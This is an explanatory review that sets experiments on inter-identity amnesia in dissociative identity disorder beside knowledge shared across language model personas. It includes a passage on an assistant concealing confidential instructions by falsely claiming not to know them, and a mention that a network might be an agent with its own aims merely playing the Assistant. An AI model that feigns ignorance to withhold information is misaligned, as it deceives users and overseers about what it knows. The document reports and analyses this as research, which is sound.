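# Amnesia Between Identities and Shared Knowledge Across Language Model Personas: The Experimental Evidence

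## Identities, personas and the test for shared memory

Dissociative identity disorder (DID), formerly called multiple personality disorder, is a psychiatric diagnosis for people who have two or more distinct identity states and recurrent gaps in memory. Many of them report that one identity cannot remember what another learned or experienced. Psychologists test this inter-identity amnesia by teaching something to one identity and testing another, and they often find that the second identity shows knowledge of the material. A large language model, the kind of network behind AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, can write in the voices of many characters, or personas. A persona may likewise deny knowing a fact that still affects its answers. In both cases, it is hard to tell how far a denial of knowledge is evidence of ignorance.

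### The disorder and its amnesia criterion

Spiegel (2025), in *Dissociative Identity Disorder*, an entry in the Merck Manual for clinicians, reports that about 1 to 1.5 per cent of the United States population has the disorder. The change of identity can be obvious, as when a patient speaks as though a spirit or a dead relative had taken over, or so slight that others notice only a sudden shift of mood or manner. Patients forget everyday events as well as stressful ones. For example, they find things in a shopping bag that they cannot account for, or arrive somewhere with no idea how they got there. They often try to hide the disorder.

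Clinicians diagnose dissociative identity disorder (DID) using the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). The amnesia criterion in the fifth edition, reprinted in Macmillan's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for Dissociative Identity Disorder*, covers repeated failures to recall daily events, important facts about oneself or traumas, provided that the failures are "inconsistent with ordinary forgetting". The criterion does not mention a barrier between identities, so a patient can meet it with any pattern of memory gaps. Inter-identity amnesia is a narrower claim and is easier to test, because an experimenter can decide what one identity learns. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, wanted the criterion changed to emphasise that the amnesia is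 subjective.

The amnesia can run in one direction or both. In *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021) define two-way amnesia as the case where neither identity reports access to the other's memories. In one-way amnesia, identity A may remember what happened to B while B remembers nothing of A. The direction matters in an experiment because testing A in a one-way case would find transfer that the patient never denied. Marsh and colleagues included only patients who reported two-way amnesia and could switch between the two identities on request.

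Researchers disagree about what causes the disorder. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* (Bachrach and Huntjens, 2025) describes three accounts. In the trauma model, dissociation is a way of surviving severe mistreatment in childhood, and in one version the personality divides into compartments with amnesia between them. In the sociocognitive model, people in real distress come to believe that they consist of several parts, under the influence of the media, their culture and suggestive therapists. The schema mode model draws on both and describes identities as extreme forms of the shifting emotional states that everyone has. Patients' reports can be sincere under all three models. The diagnosis also does not imply several people in one body. The American Psychiatric Association's *What Are Dissociative Disorders?* quotes the Sidran Institute, a trauma organisation,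 as saying that the states are "all manifestations of a single, whole person".

### One network, many personas

Developers first pre-train a language model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that hold its lasting knowledge, until it is good at predicting how documents continue. To continue a story well, the model has to represent what its characters want and believe. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, gives an example that a model completed after pre-training alone. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and does not know that he has been trying to get it himself for months. To write this, the model must represent both David's plan and the fact that Linda does not know about it.

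Marks and colleagues propose that an AI assistant is a character of this kind. In pre-training, the network learns to produce many personas. In post-training, developers refine one of them, the "Assistant", by reinforcing some of its replies in dialogues with a user and discouraging others. When someone types a question to a chatbot, the network continues the dialogue as the Assistant. The same weights produce a different character when given a different prompt.

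Marks and colleagues report that networks use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for other characters, so the personas are not fully separate. They also describe an experiment in which the Assistant's preferences appeared outside its own lines. A user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task, with heads for a sum about dice and tails for a program to poison a city's water. The text breaks off just before the result. When the model continued the user's sentence, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, the same network before post-training was typically close to even. The experiment tested a preference rather than knowledge, so it bears only indirectly on memory, but it does show that training the Assistant also changed what the model wrote for the user.

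A fact that a persona uses can be in the weights or in the context, which is the text the model can read while it writes, including the conversation so far and any instructions from the company that runs the service. All personas share the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The context belongs to one conversation. As the network processes the context, it computes temporary internal states called activations. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains how these carry information forward. The network keeps a record for each token (a word or part of a word). When it processes later tokens, it retrieves most from the earlier records that best match what it is processing. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 such links to earlier positions.

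Anyone who asks whether knowledge passes from persona A to persona B therefore has to say where the fact was. If it is in the weights, the network has it whichever persona is speaking. If A read it in one conversation and B speaks in another, there is no reason to expect B to know it. If the two take turns in a single conversation, the fact is still in the context, where the network can read it, whatever B claims to know.

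People who compare language models to DID have mostly been interested in something other than memory. In an online forum exchange, *RLHF can lead to a dangerous “multiple personality disorder” type split*, one participant suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of post-training, might leave a model with two competing identities. Two ordinary representations would clash and produce incoherent text, so one identity would be spread across many layers of the network, where researchers could hardly find it. The participant called this "a wild speculation". In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) are concerned with the accountability of language model agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools, which they describe as "ontologically dissociative". An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions or stored memory without changing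 its name, so the name can keep a good reputation when nothing behind it is stable. They compare this to a credit score for a person with DID. They draw on legal argument about who is responsible when one identity commits an offence, and report no memory tests. To the objection that the analogy trivialises patients' suffering, they answer that they compare "the governance challenge, not the subjective experience". They emphasise how little an agent retains from one conversation to the next, whereas the question of shared knowledge depends on the weights, which persist.

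### Testing B on what A learned

In the basic transfer test, an experimenter gives material to identity A, asks the patient to switch to identity B, who reports amnesia for the material, and then tests B on it. Marsh and colleagues used two 14-sentence stories, one about browsing the internet at home and one about feeding ducks in a park. Patients heard one story in each identity, and about 45 minutes later the researcher tested their memory for both.

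The test measured both recall and recognition. For recall, patients first told what they remembered without help. Those who told only one story were then asked whether they had heard any others, whether they remembered anything about being in the park, and whether they remembered feeding ducks. For recognition, patients saw 38 sentences, half of them related to the stories, and pressed a key for yes or no to show whether each was familiar. After each yes, they said whether they "remembered" the detail, meaning that they could recollect it, or only "knew" that it had happened.

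If B says yes to six sentences from A's story, the number means little by itself, since anyone might guess that a walk in a park includes a duck pond. Marsh and colleagues therefore had 21 people without DID hear only one of the stories. Their answers about the other story show how people score when they haven't heard it, and transfer is the amount by which B does better. Another 20 people heard both stories, to show how people score with ordinary memory. B's score on its own story also has to be checked, because if B does badly there too, the test may be too hard, and a poor score on A's story is not a sign of amnesia.

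Language models can allow a closer comparison than psychologists could make with human subjects, because the never-taught control can be a copy of the same network instead of a different individual. An experimenter can train one copy on a fact, leave the other alone, and ask the same persona identical questions in both.

Recall and recognition test explicit memory, which Schacter (1987), in *Implicit Memory*, defines as memory expressed in conscious recollection. Memory is implicit when past experience improves performance without any recollection. Roediger (1990) traces the distinction to the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who held that many experiences stay hidden from consciousness and still have effects. Patients with amnesia do badly on recall and recognition, yet they identify a word more readily if they saw it a short time before, an effect known as priming. An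 implicit effect of A's material on B therefore shows that a trace exists and that B's behaviour draws on it, but not that B could have recollected anything, so B's report of amnesia may still be accurate. Good recall by B would be much harder to reconcile with that report. Recognition falls in between, because a vague sense of familiarity can be enough for B to answer yes.

B's own report cannot settle any of this, because it is the claim being tested. Discussing two earlier case studies that seemed to show amnesia for personal memories, Huntjens and colleagues point out that a patient who does not mention a memory may still be able to recall it. Even an honest patient can be wrong about what they have in memory. A persona's report is arguably even weaker evidence, because the network writes "I don't know" to suit the character, and could write it for Linda while holding all the facts about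 David.

### Four reasons for "I don't know"

When B says "I don't know", there are four possible explanations, and they lead to different test results. The information may never have been stored. It may be stored but inaccessible to B in its present state. B may retrieve it without recognising it as its own, or retrieve it and withhold it.

If the information was never stored, B should do no better than never-taught people on any test, explicit or implicit, and no hint should help. With a patient, this is easy to check by switching back to A and asking for the story. If A can tell it, the information was stored. There are many cases in which a language model never stored the information. When an assistant miscounts the letter r in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues think it likely that the underlying network does not know the number either. They compare this to a story in which a character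 says that water boils at 50°C. The line reads the same whether the author meant the character to be wrong or believes it too.

Information can also be in memory but out of reach, as when someone forgets an acquaintance's name and recalls it later (Koriat, 2000). Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, demonstrated this with lists of 12 to 48 words that fell into named categories. People who saw the category names at the test recalled more words than people who did not, and the advantage grew with the length of the list. Many of the words that the group without cues failed to recall were therefore in memory, and someone in that group who said that nothing more would come might have been sincere. If the same explanation holds for DID, the switch of identity removes the useful cues, and more cues or a return to A should bring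 the material back. A model can depend on cues in a comparable way. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a network on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the network answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Without the name in the prompt, it might not have used that knowledge.

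In a less familiar case, B reaches the information but does not recognise it as its own. B picks out the right sentences but thinks it is guessing, or that the memory belongs to somebody else. The question about remembering and knowing addresses this possibility. Marsh and colleagues expected that, if material crossed between identities, patients would more often "know" the other identity's story and "remember" their own. It is doubtful how much of this applies to a persona, which may have no sense of ownership to lose. The closest equivalent an experimenter can observe is a persona giving an answer that depends on a fact but leaving that fact out when it explains the answer.

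Withholding implies that B could answer but does not. Huntjens and colleagues therefore distinguish inability from unwillingness, and note that unwillingness might point to feigning. Spiegel advises clinicians to consider deliberate feigning when a patient stands to gain by it, for instance by escaping responsibility for an act. He adds that people who feign tend to exaggerate the well-known symptoms and seem to enjoy the idea of having the disorder. In an experiment, withholding should lower the scores that a person can control and leave a trace in those that are harder to control. Bachrach and Huntjens describe a similar case without deceit, in which patients may not retrieve a painful memory when asked because they fear that doing so will make them lose control or "go crazy". These patients belong with those who cannot reach the memory, because they have not retrieved it, even though the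 obstacle is a belief about memory rather than a fault in it.

An AI assistant may withhold information routinely, as when a company instructs it to keep its instructions confidential. It can comply by saying that it cannot discuss them or that it does not know. Marks and colleagues recommend training the first reply, because the second is untrue and, on their model, training it would make the Assistant a character more willing to lie. They leave open whether anything besides the character could withhold information. The possibilities range from the network being an agent with its own aims that merely plays the Assistant to its being a neutral engine, in which case any concealment is the character's. Linda's case shows why this affects the sorting. If asked about David's plan, Linda would say that she did not know. The information was never stored for her, but the network has it and leaves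 it out of her lines because the story requires it. A finding about a persona therefore has to specify whether the character or the network lacks the information.

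## Word lists, priming and skills learned by one identity and tested in another

Most experiments on inter-identity amnesia have used material that has no personal meaning for the patient and that nobody could have learned beforehand, such as lists of vegetables, drawings of unfamiliar objects or a sequence of lights on a screen. The first studies gave mixed results, and for some years researchers thought that one identity could draw on another's knowledge only when nobody asked for it directly. Later, larger studies found that identities could also do this when asked directly.

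### Early studies with one patient and with nine

Nissen, Ross and colleagues (1988), in *Memory and Awareness in a Patient with Multiple Personality Disorder*, tested a 45-year-old woman with 22 identities. They worked with eight of these, none of whom reported remembering what the other seven had experienced. The tests took ten sessions, and usually five to ten minutes passed between one identity learning something and another being tested on it.

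The researchers learned almost nothing when they asked one identity directly about another's material. An identity called Alice rated 50 words for pleasantness. Another identity, Bonnie, then saw ten of those words mixed with ten new ones and had to circle those she thought Alice had seen. She circled none, although the researchers strongly encouraged her to guess. A third identity, Ellen, supplied five of the six easy word pairs that Alice had learned, but these were pairs like north and south, which anyone might guess. She got none of the four hard pairs, of which Alice had learned only two.

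The clearest sign of transfer between Alice and Bonnie came from a task in which knowing the other's material was a handicap. Bonnie learned ten pairs of unrelated words. Alice then had to learn the same words in different pairings, and got 1, 0, 2 and 1 out of ten right in four attempts. A week later, with ten completely new pairs, she got 4 and then 5 right. Alice became so agitated over the re-paired words that Charles, a protector identity, appeared unprompted, swore at the experimenter and left the room.

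Several other tasks gave similar results, though with small numbers. Donna read words that flashed on a screen for 50 milliseconds, and her advantage on repeated words rose from 10 to 34 percentage points after Charles had practised. Bonnie responded faster to a repeating sequence of lights once Alice had trained on it. Given word fragments such as A--A--IN (for "assassin"), Bonnie completed two of the ten words that only Alice had seen and none of ten new ones. However, she did no better on words both had seen than on words only she had seen, completing four of ten in each case. Shown four faces at a time, she picked the one Alice had seen on 5 of 12 trials. Guessing would give 3 correct on average, and 5 or more about one time in six.

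Nissen and colleagues classified the face test as implicit, which is debatable because Bonnie had to say which face she had seen before or found most familiar. The main difference from the word test was that she could not answer "none".

Some tasks showed no transfer between identities. Five identities heard the same story in turn, and recall did not improve from one to the next. Harriet recalled four parts of one story when she was the fifth to hear it, and four parts of another when she was the first. Donna looked at a drawing that explains a confusing paragraph about balloons and electric wires. Charles then read the paragraph and thought it had something to do with Marconi, but he understood it a month later, after seeing the drawing himself. Bonnie could explain only one of ten puzzling sentences when the explanations had been given to Alice, compared with eight of ten when they had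 been given to Bonnie herself. When Bonnie was given the first three letters of words, she produced Alice's words no more often than chance.

To explain the difference, Nissen and colleagues proposed that knowledge passes less easily between identities when there is room for interpretation. Two identities may understand a story differently, and so store it differently, but there are few ways to understand a light on a screen. Interpretation could also matter when the knowledge is used. The three letters in their test could begin any of ten words, so each identity could follow its own associations, whereas a fragment like A--A--IN has only one solution.

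Eich, Macaulay and colleagues (1997), in *Memory, Amnesia, and Dissociative Identity Disorder*, repeated the comparison with nine patients. With three-letter word beginnings, they found priming only when the same identity saw the words and took the test. With incomplete pictures, priming was as strong between identities as within one. Like Nissen's group, they concluded that implicit testing is necessary but not sufficient for finding transfer, because identities reported nothing when asked to remember and some implicit tests showed no transfer either.

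In *Assessing the validity of amnesia in dissociative identity disorder*, Allen and Iacono (2001) reviewed the few studies then available and found much the same division. Direct tests such as recall and recognition generally produced reports of amnesia, while indirect tests, whose purpose is less obvious, tended to show transfer. They concluded that courts should not treat a report of inter-identity amnesia as conclusive, and recommended psychophysiological measures, which depend less on what a person chooses to say.

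The first half of the conclusion, that implicit testing is necessary, has a weakness. In her Utrecht University doctoral thesis, *Apparent Amnesia*, Huntjens (2003) points out that Eich's group told one identity that another had learned some words and then asked it for those words. In her view, this measures the patient's experience of amnesia rather than the patient's memory.

### Interference between two word lists

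Huntjens therefore looked for a test that did not require B to report remembering A's material. She used interference, in which learning one list disrupts the learning of a similar one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A learns a list containing eight animals, and B then learns a second list of eight different animals and eight pieces of furniture. People who have never seen A's list recall five of the new animals and five pieces of furniture. People who have seen it still recall five pieces of furniture, since A's list had none, but only three of the new animals, because the old ones interfere. If B has no access to A's list, she should score five and five. If she recalls only three animals but five pieces of furniture, A's list has disrupted her learning, so she must have access to it in some form. A generally poor memory would lower both scores. Amnesia would also be difficult to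 feign on this test, because B would have to recall two more animals than she can, rather than simply withhold words.

In the experiment, each list had 24 words. List A contained vegetables, animals and flowers, and list B contained new vegetables and animals, as well as furniture. Huntjens tested 31 women with DID and analysed the 21 who reported complete amnesia for list A after the switch and finished the tests without difficulty. She compared them with 25 women without the disorder and with 25 feigning controls, who acted out a second identity that knew nothing of list A. If the amnesia was real, only the patients should have shown no interference.

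Learning list A interfered with patients' recall of list B. Their average score for vegetables and animals, the categories the lists shared, fell from 3.90 on list A to 2.93 on list B, while their score for the unshared category stayed level, at 3.82 and 3.95. The ordinary controls also did worse on the shared categories relative to the unshared one, and the pattern did not differ reliably between the groups. Words from list A also appeared in patients' recall of list B, at an average of 0.57 per person, compared with 0.80 for ordinary controls.

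A week later, B took a surprise recognition test containing every word from both lists and an equal number of new words. If amnesia were complete, B would recognise words from list A no more often than the new words.

| Words judged familiar | Patients | Ordinary controls | Feigning controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 50% | 91% | 69% |
| List B | 65% | 94% | 80% |
| Neither list | 14% | 22% | 18% |

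Patients said yes to half of A's words but only 14% of the new ones, so guessing cannot explain the result. Huntjens then told them that some of the words came from another identity's list and asked them to say which. This should have been easy if they had amnesia for A's words, because only list B would have been familiar. They got 63% right, about the same as the ordinary controls (66%), and they tended to assign A's words to their own list.

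Patients also said whether they "remembered" each word or only "knew" it. They remembered 37% of the words on their own list and 19% of those on A's, and only knew nearly equal shares of the two lists. The difference between the groups was not significant, and the feigning controls answered in much the same way, though the patients' pattern would fit the idea that B had access to A's words without feeling that they were her own.

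The experiment is strong evidence against complete amnesia between identities, but much weaker evidence against partial amnesia. Patients recognised 15 percentage points fewer words from A's list than from B's. The gap for ordinary controls was 3 points, but they recognised nearly every word on both lists, which left little room for a larger gap. The study had only a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between groups, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that patients had no partial amnesia. Patients also had poorer memory overall. Huntjens suggests that depression, anxiety or medication could be responsible, but had no data on these. The study also appeared that year as a journal article, *Inter-Identity Amnesia for Neutral, Episodic Information in Dissociative Identity Disorder* (2003).

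### Words heard by one identity and read by another

A defender of the barrier could argue that all of this transfer was implicit. Huntjens herself acknowledges that interference may show an implicit effect of the first list. Recognition is a more direct test, but a word can seem familiar merely because encountering it earlier made it easier to read.

Kong, Allen and Glisky (2008), in *Interidentity Memory Transfer in Dissociative Identity Disorder*, tried to reduce this possibility by having one identity hear a list of words and another later read words on a screen. They tested 7 patients and 34 controls. Participants had to accept words from one source and reject words from the other. An identity with no access to the spoken words should have been unusually good at rejecting them, because they would have seemed as new as any other word. The patients were no better at this than the controls,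 although they reported amnesia between the identities.

Much of the benefit of having seen a word comes from its printed form, so hearing the word helps far less with reading it later. B is therefore unlikely to have relied only on the ease of reading A's words. However, switching between hearing and reading does not remove every implicit effect. Huntjens explains that processing that depends on meaning is relatively insensitive to whether a person hears or reads the material, so some priming by meaning could have survived. Seven patients are also too few to show much about how transfer varies between people.

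### Priming by appearance and by meaning

If Nissen's and Eich's groups were right, B should benefit from A's experience of shapes but not of meanings. When B completes word beginnings, A's experience should help only if there is a single possible answer. Huntjens tested these predictions with the same 31 patients and control groups as in the word-list study, so the word-list and priming results do not come from independent samples. After exclusions, she analysed 22 to 26 patients, depending on the task.

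For shapes, she used line drawings of unfamiliar solid objects. About half the objects could exist, and the others had surfaces and edges that do not fit together. A studied each drawing for five seconds and showed with her hands how she would cut the object in two. A week later, B saw drawings for a tenth of a second each and judged whether each object was possible. For objects that could exist, patients were right 75% of the time when A had studied the drawing and 64% when she had not. The controls gained more (85% against 65%), but the difference in gain was not significant.

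To test priming for meaning, A judged whether the things named by a series of words were larger than a television set, and B then judged whether things were taller than they were wide. Patients averaged 1,346 milliseconds on words that A had seen and 1,471 on new ones, an improvement at least as large as that of the controls. When B instead had to say whether each thing was man-made, A's earlier work with the words made no reliable difference in any group. The benefit on the shape question therefore came from something more specific than A having read the words, namely that A had already thought about the objects' physical size.

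The results for word beginnings were less clear. When only one word and its variants fitted, as with "jui" for "juice", patients completed 67% of the beginnings of A's words and 52% of the others. When ten or more words fitted, they gave A's word 18% of the time, compared with 26% for ordinary controls and about 10% by chance. This is more than Nissen's patient managed, but unlike the controls, patients answered no faster when A had seen a matching word. The evidence for transfer is therefore weakest on the kind of task where Nissen's and Eich's groups found none.

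Huntjens gives several possible reasons why her results differed from those of the earlier studies. She tested more patients and measured response times, which can reveal effects that a count of correct answers misses. She also avoided mentioning A's material. Eich's study presented the word beginnings right after asking patients to recall the other identity's words, and Peters and colleagues, who tested four patients in 1998, told B to complete the beginnings with those words. Patients in those two studies may therefore have treated the task as a test of whether they remembered what another identity had learned, and answered accordingly.

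### A practised sequence of key presses

Only one of Huntjens's experiments produced a pattern that looked like amnesia. In it, a small rectangle appeared in one of four positions on a screen, and the participant pressed the matching key as fast as possible. Except in the first and last blocks of trials, the positions followed a repeating sequence of 12, though participants believed the order was random. People get faster at such a sequence without being able to describe it. Patients switched identity halfway through, so B would lose the benefit of A's practice if skills did not transfer between identities.

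Huntjens analysed 27 patients, 23 ordinary controls and 25 feigning controls. The ordinary controls kept improving after a short break, but patients slowed by an average of 201 milliseconds after the switch and then sped up again, as if B had started from the beginning. Nissen's patient had shown the opposite on a similar task.

But the feigning controls also slowed down, by 168 milliseconds. They could not have typed out the sequence, but they only needed to know that beginners are slow. Huntjens concluded that the patients' result could mean either amnesia or feigning, and that without the feigning group she would have reported it as evidence of amnesia. A third possibility is that people are more careful just after changing roles. Both patients and feigning controls made fewer errors immediately after the switch, which is consistent with greater care, but also with a careful imitation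 of a beginner.

### Words about abuse

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that patients do not seek therapy for forgetting word lists. If amnesia is a defence against trauma, there is no reason to expect it to stop one identity from remembering an animal's name that another identity learned. Finding that the name transfers would then be little evidence about memories that matter. Huntjens and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that most experiments of this type had used neutral material.

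The objection is partly right, but the experiments with neutral material are still relevant. Huntjens excluded patients who knew anything about the word lists, so the patients she analysed all reported complete amnesia for the lists, and the test examined that claim. It could not examine what they say about childhood abuse, and a barrier limited to such memories would be consistent with every result so far.

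To test material closer to trauma, Huntjens studied another 22 patients, with 25 ordinary and 25 feigning controls. Each identity learned a list of eight words related to sexual or physical abuse, such as "pain", eight positive words, such as "music", and eight neutral words. Two therapists who treated DID checked the abuse-related words, and patients rated them as clearly negative. If traumatic material could not pass between identities, B should include none of A's abuse-related words when recalling her own list, and should recognise almost none of them two hours later.

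Of the 19 patients who reported complete amnesia for A's list, three recalled at least one of its abuse-related words when trying to recall B's list, as did three people in each control group. In the recognition test, patients said yes to 38% of A's abuse-related words and 12% of new words of the same type. They recognised A's positive and neutral words slightly less often, at 31% and 30%, which is the opposite of what a barrier against trauma would produce.

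As with the neutral lists, patients did better on B's own words, recognising 54% of the abuse-related ones, while ordinary controls did equally well on both lists. Huntjens concluded that she could not tell whether this was partial amnesia, because the feigning controls had a similar gap (45% and 62%). She had reason to be cautious, but patients were not necessarily imitating the pattern just because other people can. The experiment does count against complete amnesia and against any extra barrier for words about abuse. *Memory transfer for emotionally valenced words between identities in dissociative identity disorder* (Huntjens, Peters and colleagues, 2007), the journal version of the study, describes the words more broadly as "emotionally valenced".

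B might still have had access to the words but not to the feelings attached to them. In another experiment with patients from the same group, A learned Turkish words, such as "bayram", as if they were translations of Dutch words such as those for incest or peace. The Turkish words were unfamiliar and at first neutral, and the pairings were random, so any feeling attached to them came from A's learning. B then saw a Turkish word for a fifth of a second, followed by a Dutch word that she had to classify as positive or negative. If the feeling had transferred from A to B, she should answer faster when the feeling A had learned for the Turkish word matched that of the Dutch word.

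Participants overall responded faster when the feelings matched, and the effect did not differ significantly between patients and controls. Huntjens interpreted this as transfer of emotional meaning. But the 19 patients analysed were on average only 5 milliseconds faster for abuse-related words and 9 milliseconds faster for positive ones, with responses taking about 750 milliseconds. The benefit was larger when the Dutch word was the exact "translation" that A had learned. This result is hard to reconcile with complete amnesia for the pairs, but it is weak evidence about the transfer of emotional meaning.

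Huntjens also accepts that a single word on a screen is very different from a remembered assault, and suggests that patients' own accounts of traumatic events, or pictures, might come closer. Dissociation may take longer to develop than the minutes, hours or days between learning and test. Her patients could switch identity on request and had spent years in therapy, which might have reduced their amnesia. All of her experiments tested new learning, but much of what patients report forgetting happened long ago. Marsh and colleagues later came somewhat closer to testing personal memory by asking patients to imagine themselves in the situations that the two stories described, and they added a second study of autobiographical memory.

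## Patients compared with people who feign amnesia and people who never saw the material

A patient who recognises little of what another identity learned may have amnesia for it, may be pretending, or may have forgotten it as anyone could. The score alone does not show which, so researchers give the same test to three groups of people without DID: those who know the material, those who know it but pretend not to, and those who have never seen it.

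### What each comparison group rules out

Never-taught controls show how well people can score by guessing, and people who learned everything show how well they can score with ordinary memory. Huntjens and colleagues included feigning controls in 2012 to test for deliberate pretence. If people who try to produce a certain pattern cannot do so, patients who show that pattern are probably not pretending. But if feigners and patients score alike, as they did on the key-press task, the test cannot distinguish amnesia from pretence. Huntjens took account of this in her thesis by limiting her conclusion of complete transfer to the tasks on which feigning had proved impossible.

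### Scoring worse than a guesser

On some tests, people reveal that they know something by denying it. Huntjens, Peters and colleagues (2006), in *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder*, gave a multiple-choice recognition test to 22 patients and three other groups: people told to feign amnesia between identities, people with ordinary memory of the material, and people who knew nothing about it and had to guess.

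Nissen's patient circled none of the words that another identity had seen, so she either did not recognize them or was unwilling to admit that she did. A multiple-choice test makes people pick an answer, so the score of someone who knows nothing is predictable. On 20 questions with four options each, that person will get about five right. A guesser would get one or none right only about once in 40 attempts, so a person who scores that low has probably been avoiding the right answers, which requires knowing some of them. In practice, a wrong answer may be more tempting than the right one, in which case even people who know nothing would score below a quarter. Testing people who never saw the material shows what score to expect from guessing on those particular questions.

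Like the feigners, the patients chose wrong answers more often than they would have by guessing. If the material had never reached memory, or had been stored but could not be retrieved, they should have scored at chance, so the result counts against both explanations of their amnesia. Huntjens and colleagues concluded that the patients were using the correct answer when they decided how to respond.

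That does not settle whether the patients did so on purpose. To look at this, the researchers had varied how far the wrong answers departed from the truth. If the right answer were "a red coat", for example, "a pink coat" would be a near miss and "a bicycle" would be far off. People planning a convincing pretence have to decide how wrong to be, and the patients did not pick the same wrong answers as the feigners. Huntjens and colleagues took this to mean that the patients were not following a well-thought-out strategy, and suggested that the patients held mistaken beliefs about their own memory.

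The evidence that the patients knew the material is stronger than the evidence about their intentions. Volunteers told to fool a researcher may think more carefully about which errors would be plausible than patients who have reported amnesia for years. A difference between the two groups therefore does not rule out that the patients were pretending in a less calculated way.

### What identity A knew of identity B's story

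Marsh and colleagues used a test on which people could just answer "no". They recruited 19 patients through clinicians at a hospital programme in Australia. Each patient chose two identities, one more aware of distressing past experiences and one less aware, and decided which would go first. The first, identity A, listened to a story through headphones and repeated every sentence in the first person, so that "you are in your house" became "I am in my house". The patient spent two minutes retelling what she could remember, then switched to identity B and did the same with another story. She then returned to A for the delayed tests, so the experiment measured what A knew of B's story. After a switch, the researcher also asked patients whether they remembered what the other identity had done, and they said they did not.

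The feigning controls were 16 professional and amateur actors. They watched an eight-minute video about DID, read three pages about the diagnosis, answered 18 questions about the identity they were inventing and had one to two weeks to practise. A professional actor taught them how to switch between identities. All participants received a $20 shopping voucher, and the actor who gave the most convincing performance would get a second voucher worth $50. The researcher who ran the tests did not know who was an actor. Four of the actors also took a structured diagnostic interview, and all four met the criteria for DID.

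Twelve patients and 14 actors remained in the analysis. In the table, "first story" is the one A heard, and "second story" is the one B heard. People without identities heard either the first story only or both stories.

| | Patients | Feigning controls | Heard first story only | Heard both stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall, first story | 20% | 39% | 53% | 42% |
| Free recall, second story | 8% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
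| Recognition, first story | 67% | 83% | 86% | 84% |
| Recognition, second story | 35% | 1% | 2% | 88% |

The free recall results were inconclusive. Patients reported less of B's story than of A's, but a gap that large would appear about 9% of the time if there were no real difference. They reported 8% of B's story, which was not reliably more than the zero scored by the actors and by people who had never heard it.

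The recognition result is much clearer. People who had not heard the second story said yes to only 2% of its sentences, so they were almost impossible to guess. Patients, who had reported no memory of the story, said yes to 35%, far below the 88% for people who had heard both stories.

### The correction and the spread between patients

The patients' average recognition score for B's story was 35%, but individual scores varied so widely that the average may not describe a typical patient. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores lie around the average, is 36 percentage points, not 18 as first printed. Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2026) corrected this figure in *Correction*, a notice published in November 2026, and left the average unchanged.

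With a standard deviation of 18, most patients could have scored between about 17% and 53%. With the corrected figure, far fewer could have scored near the average. Scores must fall between 0% and 100%, so for twelve people to average 35% with so wide a spread, at least one must have recognised about two thirds of the story or more, and at least one less than a fifth. On average, patients recognised two thirds of the story they had heard as A. If six patients had recognised nothing and the other six 70%, the results would have matched the published figures almost exactly.

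The real scores may have been distributed differently, but partial transfer in the group does not necessarily mean that each patient had partial access to the story. Some patients may have had nearly complete amnesia for it and others hardly any, although all of them reported amnesia.

### Sensitivity, or d′

A person who says yes to everything will recognise every sentence in the story, and every new sentence too. To allow for this, Marsh and colleagues also calculated a measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

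d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of the story's sentences that a person accepts, and F is the false alarm rate, the share of new sentences they accept. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts 40% of the story's sentences and 40% of the new ones has a d′ of 0, because they cannot tell one kind from the other.

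Suppose a patient sees 20 sentences from the other identity's story and 20 new ones. In this invented example, she accepts 13 of the story's sentences (65%) and one new sentence (5%). The z value of 65% is 0.39 and that of 5% is −1.64, so her d′ is 0.39 + 1.64, or 2.03. A second patient accepts one sentence of each kind, so her d′ is 0. The average d′ for the pair is about 1.02. But their average hit rate is 35% and their average false alarm rate is 5%, and putting those averages into the formula gives 1.26. The two results differ because z changes faster near 0% and 100% than near 50%.

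The same thing happens with the published figures. The patients' average d′ for B's story was 1.07, whereas calculating d′ from the average rates of 35% and 1% gives 1.94. Rates of zero add to the discrepancy. If the average was 1%, most patients must have accepted no new sentences, and analysts have to replace those zeros with a small positive number because zero has no finite z value. Calculating the group's average d′ therefore requires each person's answers.

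The patients' d′ for A's story was 2.05. For B's story, the actors scored −0.02, people who had never heard it scored 0.00, and people who had heard both stories scored 2.70. The patients differed significantly from all three groups, and did significantly worse on B's story than on A's. The statistical test assumes that scores are about equally spread out in every group, but the standard deviation of the patients' d′ values was six times that of the actors'. The patients' average on B's story is still more than three standard errors above zero when the error is calculated from their own spread, so the finding of some transfer does not depend on that assumption.

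Correcting for guessing does not remove the effect of withholding. If a patient recognises ten of B's sentences but deliberately says no to six of them, her d′ falls just as it would if she had forgotten those six.

### Remembering and knowing

Marsh and colleagues had predicted that patients would more often "remember" their own story and "know" the other. A "remember" answer is meant to indicate what the psychologist Endel Tulving called autonoetic consciousness, the sense of living through an event again. Patients did "remember" significantly more of their own story (46%) than of the other (17%), but the shares they only "knew", 22% and 27%, did not differ reliably. Patients chose "know" more often than every other group for both stories. Their memories may therefore have been less vivid in general, without a particular lack of ownership for what B had heard.

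These numbers need caution because each recognised sentence should have received only one label, yet 17% and 27% add up to 44%, more than the 35% of B's story that patients recognised. The 2026 correction reprints all three figures, so the discrepancy remains.

### Things that patients had actually done

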